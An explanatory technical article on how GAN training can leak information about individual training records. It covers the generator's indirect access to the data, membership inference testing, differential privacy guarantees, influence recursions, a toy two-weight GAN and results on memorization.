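# How GAN training leaks information about individual records, and how attackers exploit it

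## How a GAN is trained and what counts as a leak

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learns to produce artificial records resembling those in a real dataset. The records can be images, heartbeats, bank customers or hospital stays. One network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers (the latent vector) into one synthetic record. The other, the discriminator, scores how real each real or synthetic record looks. The generator never receives the real records and learns only from the discriminator's feedback.

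GANs date from 2014 and no longer lead in image generation. *SoK* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared image generators on faces, skin photographs and chest X-rays. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many small steps, generally balanced usefulness and privacy better than the GANs tested. But GANs are still in ordinary use for tables of personal data. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) lists them with diffusion and language models as current techniques. The analytics company SAS presents them as one of two popular AI methods in *What is synthetic data?*, a page that also advertises the company's own data generator.

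Health research relies heavily on GANs. Of 17 studies of synthetic long-term patient records in *A review on generative AI models for synthetic medical text, time series*, 16 had privacy as a main objective, and in most of them a GAN-based method performed best. *Synthetic data as external control arms in scarce single-arm clinical trials*, from January 2025, mainly used GANs to create comparison groups for trials that lacked one. In July 2026, *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling* still described GANs and newer table generators as widely used for health records, and warned that users must evaluate the privacy risk explicitly.

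### One round of training

Both networks start with random weights, and training repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw a batch of real records from the training data. Draw a batch of latent vectors and let the generator turn them into synthetic records.
2. Let the discriminator score both batches, then adjust its weights so that it separates them better.
3. Draw fresh latent vectors, generate new synthetic records and score those too.
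4. Hold the discriminator fixed. Work out how a small change in each of the generator's weights would change the scores, and shift the weights in the direction that makes the synthetic records look more real.

The quantity in step 4 is a gradient, passed backwards from the score through the discriminator to the generator. It is the main feedback the discriminator provides. Steps 1 and 2 often run several times for each run of steps 3 and 4. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) used batches of 64 and five discriminator updates per generator update.

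The original objective puts both networks into one formula:

$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]}_{\text{real records}} \; + \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]}_{\text{synthetic records only}}$$

Here $x$ is a real record, $z$ is a latent vector, $G(z)$ is the synthetic record generated from it, and $D(\cdot)$ is the discriminator's score, its estimated probability that the input is real. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over either the distribution of real records $p_{\text{data}}$ (in practice, the training set) or the noise distribution $p_z$. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase the total and the generator to decrease it.

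The term with the real records does not depend on the generator, so it drops out of the generator's gradient. The generator's update uses only the term with synthetic records, but that term contains $D$, whose weights were trained on real records in earlier rounds.

According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), this minimax version is mostly of theoretical interest. A common practical choice is the non-saturating loss, in which the discriminator keeps its objective and the generator minimizes

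$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log D(G(z))].$$

The reason is that the non-saturating loss gives the generator a stronger signal early in training, when the discriminator confidently rejects synthetic records. If the discriminator gives a synthetic record a score of 0.01, the slope of the minimax loss has size 0.01 and the slope of the non-saturating loss has size 0.99, both measured with respect to the raw score that the discriminator converts into a probability. The signal from the non-saturating loss is therefore about a hundred times stronger. The non-saturating loss doesn't include any real records either.

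Arjovsky and colleagues changed the objective more thoroughly. In a Wasserstein GAN the discriminator, $f_w$ with weights $w$, outputs any number instead of a probability. Because it no longer classifies, as *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains, it goes by the name of critic. It maximizes

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f_w(x)]}_{\text{real records}} \; - \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[f_w(G(z))]}_{\text{synthetic records only}}$$

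while the generator minimizes $-\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[f_w(G(z))]$. With the best possible critic, the gap between the two averages is proportional to the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of moving probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. This works only if the critic's score cannot change faster than some fixed multiple of the distance between two inputs (a Lipschitz constraint). Arjovsky and colleagues enforced that by clipping every weight to a small range, which they themselves called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* replaced clipping with a penalty on the critic's gradient at random points between real and synthetic records. Real records therefore enter that critic's loss in two places, and the generator's loss still in none.

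### The argument from indirect access

An ordinary GAN's generator gets no real record as input, and people find this reassuring. In September 2025, AI Magazine (2025) reported a keynote by Iain Brown, head of data science at SAS Northern Europe, whose team had used GANs to create synthetic examples of risky borrowers for credit scoring. "The generative model never, ever sees real data," Brown told the audience, adding that the discriminator had seen some. The article goes straight on to discuss privacy by design, including differential privacy, so it implies more than states that a generator that never sees real data is private. It then reports an audit that found real customer names in a synthetic financial dataset. Healthcare Digital (2025) printed the same remarks for a medical readership in December.

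*Synthetic ECG signal generation using generative neural networks* (Adib, Afghah and colleagues, 2025) states more explicitly that a GAN learns the distribution of real heartbeats "without any linkage or traceability" between generated and real data, as privacy concerns require.

Spelled out, the argument runs:

- **Premise: no direct input.** During training the generator receives random noise and the discriminator's feedback, and never a real record.
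- **Premise: no input, no information.** A network that never receives a record cannot carry information specific to that record.
- **Premise: limited release.** The data holder releases only the generator or the synthetic records it produces.
- **Conclusion.** The release reveals nothing about any individual in the training data.

The premise about direct input holds for the three losses above, but not for every model called a GAN. One of the five models that Adib and colleagues tested combines a GAN with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and rebuilds it. This hybrid's generator loss compares the output directly with real heartbeats. CTGAN, a popular GAN for tabular data, draws the conditions it feeds to its generator from the real data.

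The argument depends mostly on the claim of "no input, no information", about which specialists are much less confident. *An Auto-Encoder based Membership Inference Attack against Generative Adversarial Network* accepts that the generator has no access to the training data but says that sensitive information still reaches it through the gradients. Plein, Turcotte and colleagues (2026), who are sympathetic to the argument, replaced the generator in *SecretFan* with a fuzzer, a program that produces random inputs in a specified format, normally to test software. A classifier trained on the private data identified which of the fuzzer's rows passed for real, and the fuzzer mutated those rows further. They write that the fuzzer "never sees the private data", but concede that private information could "still" flow to it through the classifier's feedback. They found no exact copies in any of eight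 datasets, but they ran no attacks.

### Leaks and population facts

Here, a leak is a difference that one person's record makes to what the data holder releases, compared with the same training run without that record.

Suppose a hospital trains a GAN on patients it has treated for hepatitis C and publishes the synthetic records. In those records, patients who drink heavily often develop liver scarring. An insurer who knows that a client has hepatitis C and drinks heavily will now expect scarring. That may be bad for the client, but the insurer would have reached the same conclusion if the client had gone to another hospital. The link between drinking and scarring is a fact about a population, and the hospital publishes the data so that people can find such facts. Now suppose the insurer does not know about the infection, but has the client's age and blood values and can work out from the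 release that this exact record was in the training data. The insurer then learns the diagnosis, because every patient in that dataset had the virus. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar case to show why mere presence in a dataset can be sensitive. It treats inferring statistical properties of the training distribution as a separate goal for an attacker.

Resemblance alone does not show which of the two has happened. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis* uses a synthetic patient record nearly identical to a real one as its example of a leak. If the patient is typical, the generator might have produced such a record even without that patient in its training data. In Plein and colleagues' smallest dataset, of 303 heart patients, 7.2% of the synthetic rows matched a real patient when the comparison ignored one column. Without the same count for patients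 outside the training data, nobody can tell how much of this is coincidence. A leak can also occur without a near-copy, if a record changes the output in a subtler but detectable way.

### What may be exposed

What an attacker can detect depends on what the attacker gets to examine:

- **A synthetic dataset of fixed size.** The attacker can compare known records with it and little else. *A deep learning approach to private data sharing of medical images* restricted the release to such a dataset because this makes attacks much more difficult.
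- **The generator.** With black-box access the attacker can request synthetic records without limit, and sometimes choose the latent vectors. With white-box access the attacker also has the weights.
- **The discriminator.** This network did read the real records, so the argument from indirect access offers it no cover.
- **Training signals.** Gradients, losses or updated weights can pass between machines while training is under way. This happens in federated learning, where the data stay on users' devices and a central server coordinates.

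Two by-products can also leak information. Chung and colleagues consider the release of a classifier trained on synthetic images, which may carry traces of the originals. Ganev and De Cristofaro point to the similarity scores that vendors compute from the sensitive data and show clients for each synthetic dataset. They also report that between about 2018 and 2022 vendors typically used a model to make one dataset and then discarded it, whereas many products now let customers query the model itself.

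### Membership inference as a game

Researchers usually test for leaks with membership inference, which means deciding whether a known record was in the training data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) formalized it as an experiment, which Salem and colleagues restate as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger draws a training set from the population, trains the model on it and flips a fair coin. Depending on the result, the challenger picks a record from either the training set or the population at large. The attacker receives that record and the model, and guesses how the coin landed. For a GAN, the attacker receives the record and, in place of the model, whichever item the data holder has exposed from the list above.

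A random guess is correct half the time, so the natural measure of an attacker's success is the advantage, $2\Pr[\text{correct}] - 1$, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attacker. When the record is picked at random, the advantage measures the average person's risk, but Salem and colleagues note that the risk for outliers can be much higher. Letting the attacker choose the record measures the worst case.

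Most attacks give each record a score, where a higher score means "more likely a member", and the attacker labels every record above some threshold a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members above it. A popular summary over all thresholds is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

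The AUC can mislead badly. Take 1,000 members, 1,000 non-members and two attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Recognizes 20 members for certain, scores everyone else at random | Recognizes 200 non-members for certain, scores everyone else at random |
| AUC | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.60 |
| Members found at the cost of one false accusation | about 21 | about 1 |
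| True-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Attack B has the better AUC but cannot confidently identify any member, while Attack A performs near chance on average but fully exposes 20 people. For this reason, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued for reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Their example, which behaves like Attack B, guesses that the images on which an image classifier's error is lowest are members. It was right 60% of the time overall but found no members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) reports the same pattern for this kind of attack, with an AUC of 0.61 and near-chance detection at low false-positive rates. The low-rate standard was still in use in 2026, when *Revisiting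 the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* singled out Carlini and colleagues' attack, LiRA, for its strength at extremely low false-positive rates.

A low false-positive rate matters even more in real attacks, where members are rare. If 100 patients in a city of 100,000 are in the dataset, testing everyone in the city with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly label 999 people as members.

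### Differential privacy

A failed attack proves little, since a better one may succeed. Differential privacy is a guarantee against all attacks at once, including those nobody has invented. Two datasets are neighbouring if one becomes the other when a single record is removed. A randomized procedure $\mathcal{A}$, such as a training algorithm, is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if for all neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$, in either order, and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

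$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that one record can hardly change the odds of any outcome. $\delta$ allows for a small probability of failure. In *A Survey of Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Networks*, Fan recommends keeping $\delta$ below one divided by the number of records. Some versions of the definition swap one record for another instead of removing it. A swap amounts to a removal and an addition, so $\varepsilon$ values from the two versions are not directly comparable.

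The definition limits how well an attacker can do in the membership game. Let $S$ be all the outputs that would lead the attacker to say a particular person's record was in the training data, with everyone else's records held the same. The probability of $S$ is the true-positive rate when that record is in the data and the false-positive rate when it isn't. So the true-positive rate can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate can be at most about 0.27% with $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 15% with $\varepsilon = 5$. With $\varepsilon = 8$ the formula allows more than 100%, so it sets no limit at that false-positive rate.

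The differential privacy guarantee is a property of the training procedure, so inspecting a finished synthetic dataset can't establish it. The guarantee also covers anything computed from the procedure's output without going back to the data, a rule known as post-processing. It doesn't hide facts about the population. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes the aim of differentially private synthetic data as preserving the overall trends of the source while protecting individuals. The hospital's finding about drinking and liver scarring could therefore still show up in the synthetic data, and the insurer could still apply it to a client.

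## How one record reaches the generator

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the paper that introduced GANs, Goodfellow et al. (2014) wrote that the generator learns "only with gradients flowing through the discriminator". Real records shape the discriminator, so keeping them out of the generator's input prevents leakage only if those gradients carry nothing specific to any one record.

The absence of real records from the generator's loss is no reason to think that an ordinary generator is private. *Generalization in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a theoretical paper on privacy, concentrates on the discriminator's loss because the generator's "does not explicitly touch the original training data". That choice is sound if the aim is to limit what the discriminator learns from that data. When the discriminator's training is differentially private, the guarantee extends to the generator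 by post-processing.

### Comparing two runs

Leave-one-out compares the same training run with and without one record, and this comparison defines a leak. The resulting difference in the trained weights is the record's influence. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), which studies diffusion models, defines the leave-one-out effect for any number that measures a model's behaviour, and notes that retraining once for every record takes far too much computation.

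*Influence Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Terashita, Ohashi and colleagues, 2021) showed how to estimate the comparison for a GAN without retraining, and *Data Cleansing for GANs* (Terashita, Ohashi and Hara, 2025) extended the method. The researchers wanted to find training records that make a GAN worse, so that a developer can delete them. They did not set out to study privacy, so using their work to explain leakage is an inference.

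The two runs start from the same random weights and use the same latent vectors and the same batches, except that one run omits record $j$ from every batch that contained it. That run still divides by the original batch size when averaging, so the other records count exactly as much as before.

Write $\theta_G$ for the generator's weights and $\theta_D$ for the discriminator's. Each network moves its weights against the gradient of its own loss:

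$$\theta_G^{t+1} = \theta_G^{t} - \eta_G \nabla_{\theta_G} L_G, \qquad \theta_D^{t+1} = \theta_D^{t} - \eta_D \nabla_{\theta_D} L_D$$

The learning rates $\eta_G$ and $\eta_D$ set the step sizes. As before, only $L_D$ contains real records. Let $\Delta_G^t$ and $\Delta_D^t$ be the weights in the run without record $j$ minus the weights in the run with it. Both differences start at zero.

### The recursion

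Suppose record $j$ first comes up at step $t$, in a batch of $m$ records. The run without it lacks one term in the discriminator's gradient, so after that step

$$\Delta_D^{t+1} = \frac{\eta_D}{m}\,\nabla_{\theta_D}\,\ell(x_j), \qquad \Delta_G^{t+1} = 0$$

where $\ell(x_j)$ is the record's own term in the discriminator's loss. The discriminators now differ. The generators are still identical.

At the next step the two generators compute their gradients against different discriminators, so the gradients differ too. To a first approximation the difference is $J_{GD}\,\Delta_D$, where

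$$J_{GD} = \nabla_{\theta_D} \nabla_{\theta_G} L_G$$

is a matrix with a row for every generator weight and a column for every discriminator weight. Each entry gives the change in one generator weight's gradient per unit of change in one discriminator weight. Three similar matrices cover the other combinations: $J_{GG}$ for the effect of the generator's weights on its own gradient, and $J_{DD}$ and $J_{DG}$ for the effects of the discriminator's and the generator's weights on the discriminator's gradient. Together they give the recursion for the whole run:

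$$\Delta_G^{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_G J_{GG})\,\Delta_G^{t} \;-\; \eta_G J_{GD}\,\Delta_D^{t}$$

$$\Delta_D^{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_D J_{DD})\,\Delta_D^{t} \;-\; \eta_D J_{DG}\,\Delta_G^{t} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\eta_D}{m}\,\nabla_{\theta_D}\,\ell(x_j)}_{\text{only if the batch contained } j}$$

Term by term:

- $(I - \eta_G J_{GG})\,\Delta_G$ is the change already in the generator. The curvature of the generator's own loss shrinks, stretches or rotates it.
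- $-\eta_G J_{GD}\,\Delta_D$ is the crossing from the discriminator to the generator.
- $(I - \eta_D J_{DD})\,\Delta_D$ is what the discriminator retains of its earlier change.
- $-\eta_D J_{DG}\,\Delta_G$ is the way back. A changed generator makes different synthetic records, and these change what the discriminator learns next.
- The last term is the record itself. It recurs each time the record comes up, normally once per epoch (a full pass through the training data).

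(The 2021 paper prints a plus sign before $J_{GD}$ in one equation. Its own general formula gives a minus, as does the 2025 paper.)

The real record appears only in the discriminator's line. If $J_{GD}$ were zero, $\Delta_G$ would always be zero, and "no input, no information" would be true. But then the generator's gradient would not depend on the discriminator, so the generator could learn nothing from it. A working GAN therefore needs a nonzero $J_{GD}$. How much of a particular record's $\Delta_D$ reaches the generator remains an open question.

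Some common methods roughly estimate a record's influence on an ordinary classifier without using second derivatives. Terashita and colleagues noted in 2025 that a simple extension of these methods to GANs would miss the record's effect on the generator, because the matrix of second derivatives is the only link between the two networks.

The one-step delay comes from updating both networks simultaneously, which simplifies the algebra. In the usual training cycle, the discriminator updates first, so the record influences the generator within the same round.

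### A GAN with two weights

A very small GAN shows the whole path. Its records are single numbers. The critic is $D(x) = wx$, with a penalty of $w^2/2$ in its loss that keeps $w$ small. The generator is $G(z) = \theta + z$, where the noise $z$ has mean zero, so all it can do is shift the noise up or down. With Wasserstein losses and both learning rates at 0.1, the updates are

$$w^{t+1} = w^t + 0.1\,(\bar{x} - \theta^t - \bar{z} - w^t), \qquad \theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + 0.1\,w^t$$

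where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{z}$ are the averages of the real records and the noise in the batch. Start at $w = \theta = 0$ with a batch of 10 that includes a record $x = 1$.

1. **First update.** The record adds $0.1 \times 1/10 = 0.01$ to $w$, so without it $w$ ends up 0.01 lower. $\theta$ does not move in either run, because $w$ is still zero when the generator computes its gradient.
2. **Second update.** The generator adds $0.1 \times w$ to $\theta$. Since $w$ is 0.01 lower without the record, $\theta$ ends up 0.001 lower.

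In the recursion, the generator's gradient is $-w$, so $J_{GD} = -1$ and the crossing term is $-0.1 \times (-1) \times (-0.01) = -0.001$. The recursion is exact here because every gradient is linear in the weights. The other nine records and the noise cancel because both runs share them. A record at $x = 10$ would have ten times the effect.

What happens next depends on how often the record comes back. The table gives the change in each weight when the record is missing.

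| After update | Record in the first batch only: $w$ | Record in the first batch only: $\theta$ | Record in every batch: $w$ | Record in every batch: $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0100 | 0 | −0.0100 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.0090 | −0.0010 | −0.0190 | −0.0010 |
| 3 | −0.0080 | −0.0019 | −0.0270 | −0.0029 |
| 13 | +0.0003 | −0.0058 | −0.0579 | −0.0505 |
| 100 | +0.0001 | −0.0000 | −0.0003 | −0.1007 |

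A record that appears only once has its largest effect on $\theta$ after 13 updates. The effect then fades as later batches pull both runs back to the same value. If the ten records are the whole training set, the record returns in every batch and the difference in $\theta$ settles at 0.1. This is because training moves $\theta$ towards the average of the real records, and taking a 1 out of a sum of ten numbers lowers that average by 0.1. The generator reaches this average without ever receiving a record. The difference in $w$ returns to zero, so in this toy only the final generator keeps a trace of the record.

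The record's measured influence depends on the divisor used after the removal. Dividing by 9 would in effect compare the record with the average of the other nine, so a record equal to that average would have no influence.

A record can be less exposed than its influence on $\theta$ might suggest. The 0.1 is the difference between runs that share all their random draws, which an attacker does not know. Suppose the noise is standard normal and the attacker knows the other nine records. The random latent vectors make the final $\theta$ vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.075. The attacker's best guess from $\theta$ about whether $x = 1$ was in the training data is then right about 75% of the time, against 50% for a coin flip, which is still a serious leak.

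In a training set of 1,000 records, the same record would shift the average by only 0.001. More generally, *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of training, samples from an ordinary GAN have a weak differential privacy guarantee even without a special training method. The guarantee weakens in proportion to $n/m$, where $n$ is the number of synthetic records and $m$ here is the number of training records. A larger training set therefore strengthens the guarantee, but not if the data holder always releases as many synthetic records as there are real ones, because $n/m$ then stays at 1.

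### Slopes at the synthetic samples

The recursion shows that a change can cross to the generator. The chain rule shows where on the discriminator's surface it has to be. Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *GS-WGAN*, split the generator's gradient into two factors. For a Wasserstein loss and a batch of $m$ latent vectors it is

$$\nabla_{\theta_G} L_G = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \underbrace{\left(\frac{\partial G(z_i)}{\partial \theta_G}\right)^{\!\top}}_{\text{generator's own response}} \; \underbrace{\nabla_x D(x)\Big|_{x = G(z_i)}}_{\text{slope at a synthetic record}}$$

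The first factor is how much each number in the synthetic record changes when a generator weight changes. It depends only on the generator and the latent vector. The second factor is the discriminator's slope at that synthetic record, which gives the direction the record would have to move to look more real and how fast its score would rise. The slopes contain all the discriminator's feedback in that step. In the toy GAN, the first factor is 1 and the slope is $w$.

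Chen and colleagues treat the first factor as independent of the training data, so they add privacy noise only to the second. This is correct for a single step, but over a whole run the first factor also depends on the generator's current weights, which earlier slopes have shaped. Their method still works because they added noise to those earlier slopes too, whereas an ordinary GAN adds none.

The non-saturating loss also multiplies each slope by one minus the probability the discriminator assigns to the synthetic record being real. The generator's update then depends on the discriminator's score as well as its slope, but still only at the synthetic record.

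A change in the discriminator's output away from the batch's synthetic records therefore has no effect on the generator at that step. Suppose that training on $x_j$ raised the critic's score in a bell-shaped bump around $x_j$, with height $h$ and a standard deviation of 1, and changed nothing else. A synthetic record at distance 1 would get an extra slope of $0.61h$ towards $x_j$. At distance 3 the extra slope would be $0.03h$, and at distance 5 about $0.00002h$. At $x_j$ it would be zero, because the top of the bump is flat. If every synthetic record in the batch were five or more units away, the generator would receive almost no information about $x_j$.

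The bump may still reach the generator later because it is stored in the discriminator's weights, and the term $(I - \eta_D J_{DD})\,\Delta_D$ carries it forward from step to step. Its slope can still affect a synthetic record that lands nearby a thousand steps later, unless the discriminator's further training has flattened it.

In a real discriminator, an adjustment for one record can also change the slope far from that record, because a neural network uses the same weights for all its inputs. The toy critic is the extreme case because its single weight sets the slope everywhere, so the record at $x = 1$ changes the feedback to every synthetic record. A deep network falls somewhere between the toy critic and the bump, depending on its architecture and how long it has trained.

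The generator's update holds the discriminator fixed, so, as *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) shows, the generator's gradient ignores how the best discriminator would change in response to the generator. The real records still affect the update because they helped set the discriminator's weights. Those weights are constant during the update, but their values differ between the two runs.

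### Loss values and gradients

Training software usually computes the loss and its gradient together, and people easily confuse them. The gradient trains the generator, and the update formulas don't use the loss value, which is a single number.

The two can carry quite different information. In the toy GAN the critic's loss is

$$L_D = -w\bar{x} + w(\theta + \bar{z}) + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$$

At the first update $w$ is zero, so the loss is zero for every possible set of records, and no one could learn anything about the records from a log of it. The gradient at that update is $\bar{z} - \bar{x}$, which contains the records' average. The loss can also change without affecting what the generator learns. For example, adding 5 to the critic's score for every input lowers the generator's loss by 5 but leaves all the slopes the same, so the generator's update doesn't change.

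The slopes also contain far more numbers than the loss. Each slope has as many numbers as a record, so a batch of 100 synthetic images of 28 by 28 pixels produces 78,400 numbers, while the loss is a single number. In the federated version of GS-WGAN, the discriminators stay with the data on users' devices, which send these slopes to the server that trains the generator. Although the real records and the generator are on different machines, Chen and colleagues still have each device clip its slopes and add noise before sending them.

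Loss values become a privacy risk when someone records, shares or acts on them. The discriminator's loss includes an average over real records, so a published training log is a series of statistics about private data. The generator's loss has no such average, but it depends on the discriminator's weights, so it can also reveal information about the records. In the toy GAN, the generator's loss at the second update is $-w\bar{z}$, and by then $w$ depends on the record.

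A record can also affect the generator without going through $J_{GD}$ if the data holder uses a loss value to make decisions. Suppose the data holder saves a copy of the generator (a checkpoint) every 1,000 steps and releases the one that scores best against real data. If two checkpoints are almost tied, a single record can change which one is released, and the released weights then differ by all the updates made between the two checkpoints. The same can happen if the data holder uses a loss value to decide when to stop training. The recursion misses both effects because it assumes that the two runs end at the same step.

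Records that neither network trained on can have this kind of influence too. Terashita and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to choose among differently cleaned cat-image generators for a set of example images in their 2025 paper. FID compares features of real and generated images, and is lower for better generators. The real images were a validation set of 1,111 cat photographs. No discriminator had trained on these photographs, but they affected which generators the example images came from.

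### How well the estimates match retraining

The recursion chains together a linear approximation for each training step, but a deep network is far from linear, so in 2021 Terashita and colleagues checked the recursion against real retraining. They trained two GANs for 50 epochs, a small one on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution and a DCGAN (an early GAN for images) on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

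From each training set they picked 200 records at random. For each record, they used the recursion to predict how the generator's quality score would change if the record were missing, then reran the training without it and measured the actual change. The score for the points was log-likelihood. For the digits they used both FID and the inception score, which rewards images that are varied and easy to classify. They compared the predicted and actual rankings of the records using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

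The predicted ranking was significantly better than a random one for all three scores, but it became less accurate as the researchers traced the effect back over more epochs (1, 5, 10, 20 and all 50).

Tracing back one epoch meant that both the prediction and the retraining left the record out of only the last epoch. The most accurate results therefore describe a record that was used in 49 epochs and left out of one. Estimating what the generator would look like if the record had never been in the dataset requires tracing back all 50 epochs, where the estimates are least accurate.

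The 2025 study shows how quickly accuracy can fall. It used 100 records per test and added a second estimator. This estimator ignores the path of training and estimates how far the point where training settles would move. The simple GAN in the table has four weights and learns a one-dimensional normal distribution.

| Average Kendall's tau after this many training steps | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
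|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple GAN, recursion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DCGAN, recursion | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| DCGAN, settling-point estimator (100 terms) | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

For the DCGAN, one epoch is 100 steps. Individual runs varied widely around the averages. At 1,000 steps, the middle 80% of runs had values from 0.10 to 0.92, and the recursion was not significantly better than a random ranking.

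The settling-point estimator adapts influence functions, a standard tool for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. Researchers disagree about when the tool is valid. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) objects that it assumes a strictly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which neural networks don't have. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) calls this requirement a common misconception and says that influence functions work at any strict local minimum, predicting how that minimum moves. GAN training may not reach even a local minimum, because the two networks have opposing objectives and training need not settle anywhere. The results are consistent with this. On the simple GAN, which does settle, the estimator ranked the records almost perfectly after 10,000 steps when it used enough terms. On the DCGAN, it was close to useless after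 500 steps.

The falling numbers show that the estimate becomes less accurate, not that a record's influence fades. Terashita and colleagues proved an upper bound on the estimate's error that grows exponentially with the number of steps whenever a training update can enlarge small differences between the two runs. Such updates could also make the true difference grow, but an upper bound can't prove that they do.

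The short-range results matter most for the argument from indirect access. The two runs share all their randomness, so removing a record could change the synthetic images only if information about that record reached the generator. The images did change, and an estimate that reaches the generator only through $J_{GD}$ put the changes nearly in the right order. Kendall's tau compares only orderings, so these numbers don't show how large the changes were, and one record's effect could be too small for an attacker to find.

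### The records that made the generator worse

Both studies then deleted the records that the recursion had marked as harmful. In the 2021 digit experiment, Terashita and colleagues left 25,000 of 50,000 training images out of the last epoch. FID improved by 0.38 when they chose the images by their estimated influence on FID and by 0.01 when they chose at random, but it got worse by 1.09 when they used an outlier detector.

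The harmful records were mostly ordinary ones, in regions where the generator already produced too many samples. When a generator made too many 1s, many of the images marked as harmful were 1s. After these images were deleted, some latent vectors that used to give a 1 gave another digit. The recursion suggests this happens because the discriminator, trained on fewer real 1s, tends to score that region lower, so its slopes pull synthetic images there less strongly.

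The pattern was similar in 2025, when Terashita and colleagues fine-tuned StyleGAN, a larger image generator, on 3,336 cat photographs. The harmful photographs mostly showed striped yellow cats, which were common in the data. Many of the helpful ones showed rarer cats, such as cats without stripes. After the deletion and retraining, some latent vectors that had produced the common kind of cat produced a rare kind instead. The retraining repeated the original run's random draws, so different draws do not explain the change, but the researchers were able to do only one run.

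Unusual records can be harmful too. In a one-dimensional test, the researchers drew 5% of the training points from a distant second distribution that the generator was not supposed to learn. The recursion correctly marked those points as harmful.

A privacy analyst can't use these rankings as they are, because they order records by their effect on a quality score. A record could change the generator's weights considerably without changing FID. The switched digits and cats also came from deleting many records at once, so the evidence for single records comes from the rankings in the retraining tests.

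## Whether indirect access prevents copying

Copying is the most obvious way for a generator to leak a record. GANs trained on small datasets have reproduced their training images almost exactly, even though the generator has only indirect access to those images. The usual training objective does not penalize copying.

### Copying as a solution

Bousquet, Livni and Moran (2020), in *Synthetic Data Generators*, study GAN training as a game. Both players know a fixed collection $\mathcal{D}$ of tests, each of which gives every possible record a 0 or a 1. In each round the generator proposes a probability distribution $p$. The discriminator, which knows the real distribution, returns a test whose average on real records differs from its average under $p$ by more than a tolerance $\gamma$. The generator uses that test to improve its proposal. It wins when no such test is left, that is, when

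$$\sup_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \left| \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{real}}}[d(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[d(x)] \right| \le \gamma$$

The left side is the largest difference that any test in the collection can find.

A generator can win this game by copying. Bousquet and colleagues imagine a program that is meant to compose new jazz tunes and is tested by all the world's music experts, of whom there are at most 7 billion. Suppose each expert's verdict on each tune is a fixed yes or no. A standard statistical bound then shows that with about 1,400 training tunes, a program that replays them at random will, with 99% probability, get an average verdict from every expert that is within 0.1 of that expert's average for jazz as a whole. The objective compares only averages, so it doesn't penalize a synthetic record for matching a training record.

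Copying works even better in practice, because the discriminator has no access to the true distribution. It compares synthetic records with the training set, so the difference is zero if the generator copies that set exactly.

Bousquet and colleagues write that the generator may avoid solutions that memorize the data because its access to the data is indirect, or "masked". But they add that information about the data could still "leak" through the discriminator's feedback.

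As an extreme case, suppose that for every possible record there is a test that gives 1 to that record and 0 to all others. If the discriminator works from $m$ training records, the generator never produces record $x_j$, and the tolerance is below $1/m$, the discriminator may return the test for $x_j$, which identifies the record completely. With a looser tolerance, the discriminator cannot return this test unless the record has duplicates. A single record could still change which of two other tests the discriminator returns, which would be a smaller leak.

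### Private synthesis and private learning

The main theorem in the same paper shows that a collection of tests allows differentially private synthetic data exactly when a differentially private algorithm can learn from that collection. Learning here means receiving labelled examples and choosing a test from the collection that predicts the labels almost as well as the best one.

Bousquet and colleagues turn private learning into private synthesis by using a private learner as the discriminator, so every test it returns is differentially private. The generator receives only those tests, which makes its proposals post-processing. Privacy loss adds up across rounds, but the total stays bounded because the generator can succeed in a limited number of them.

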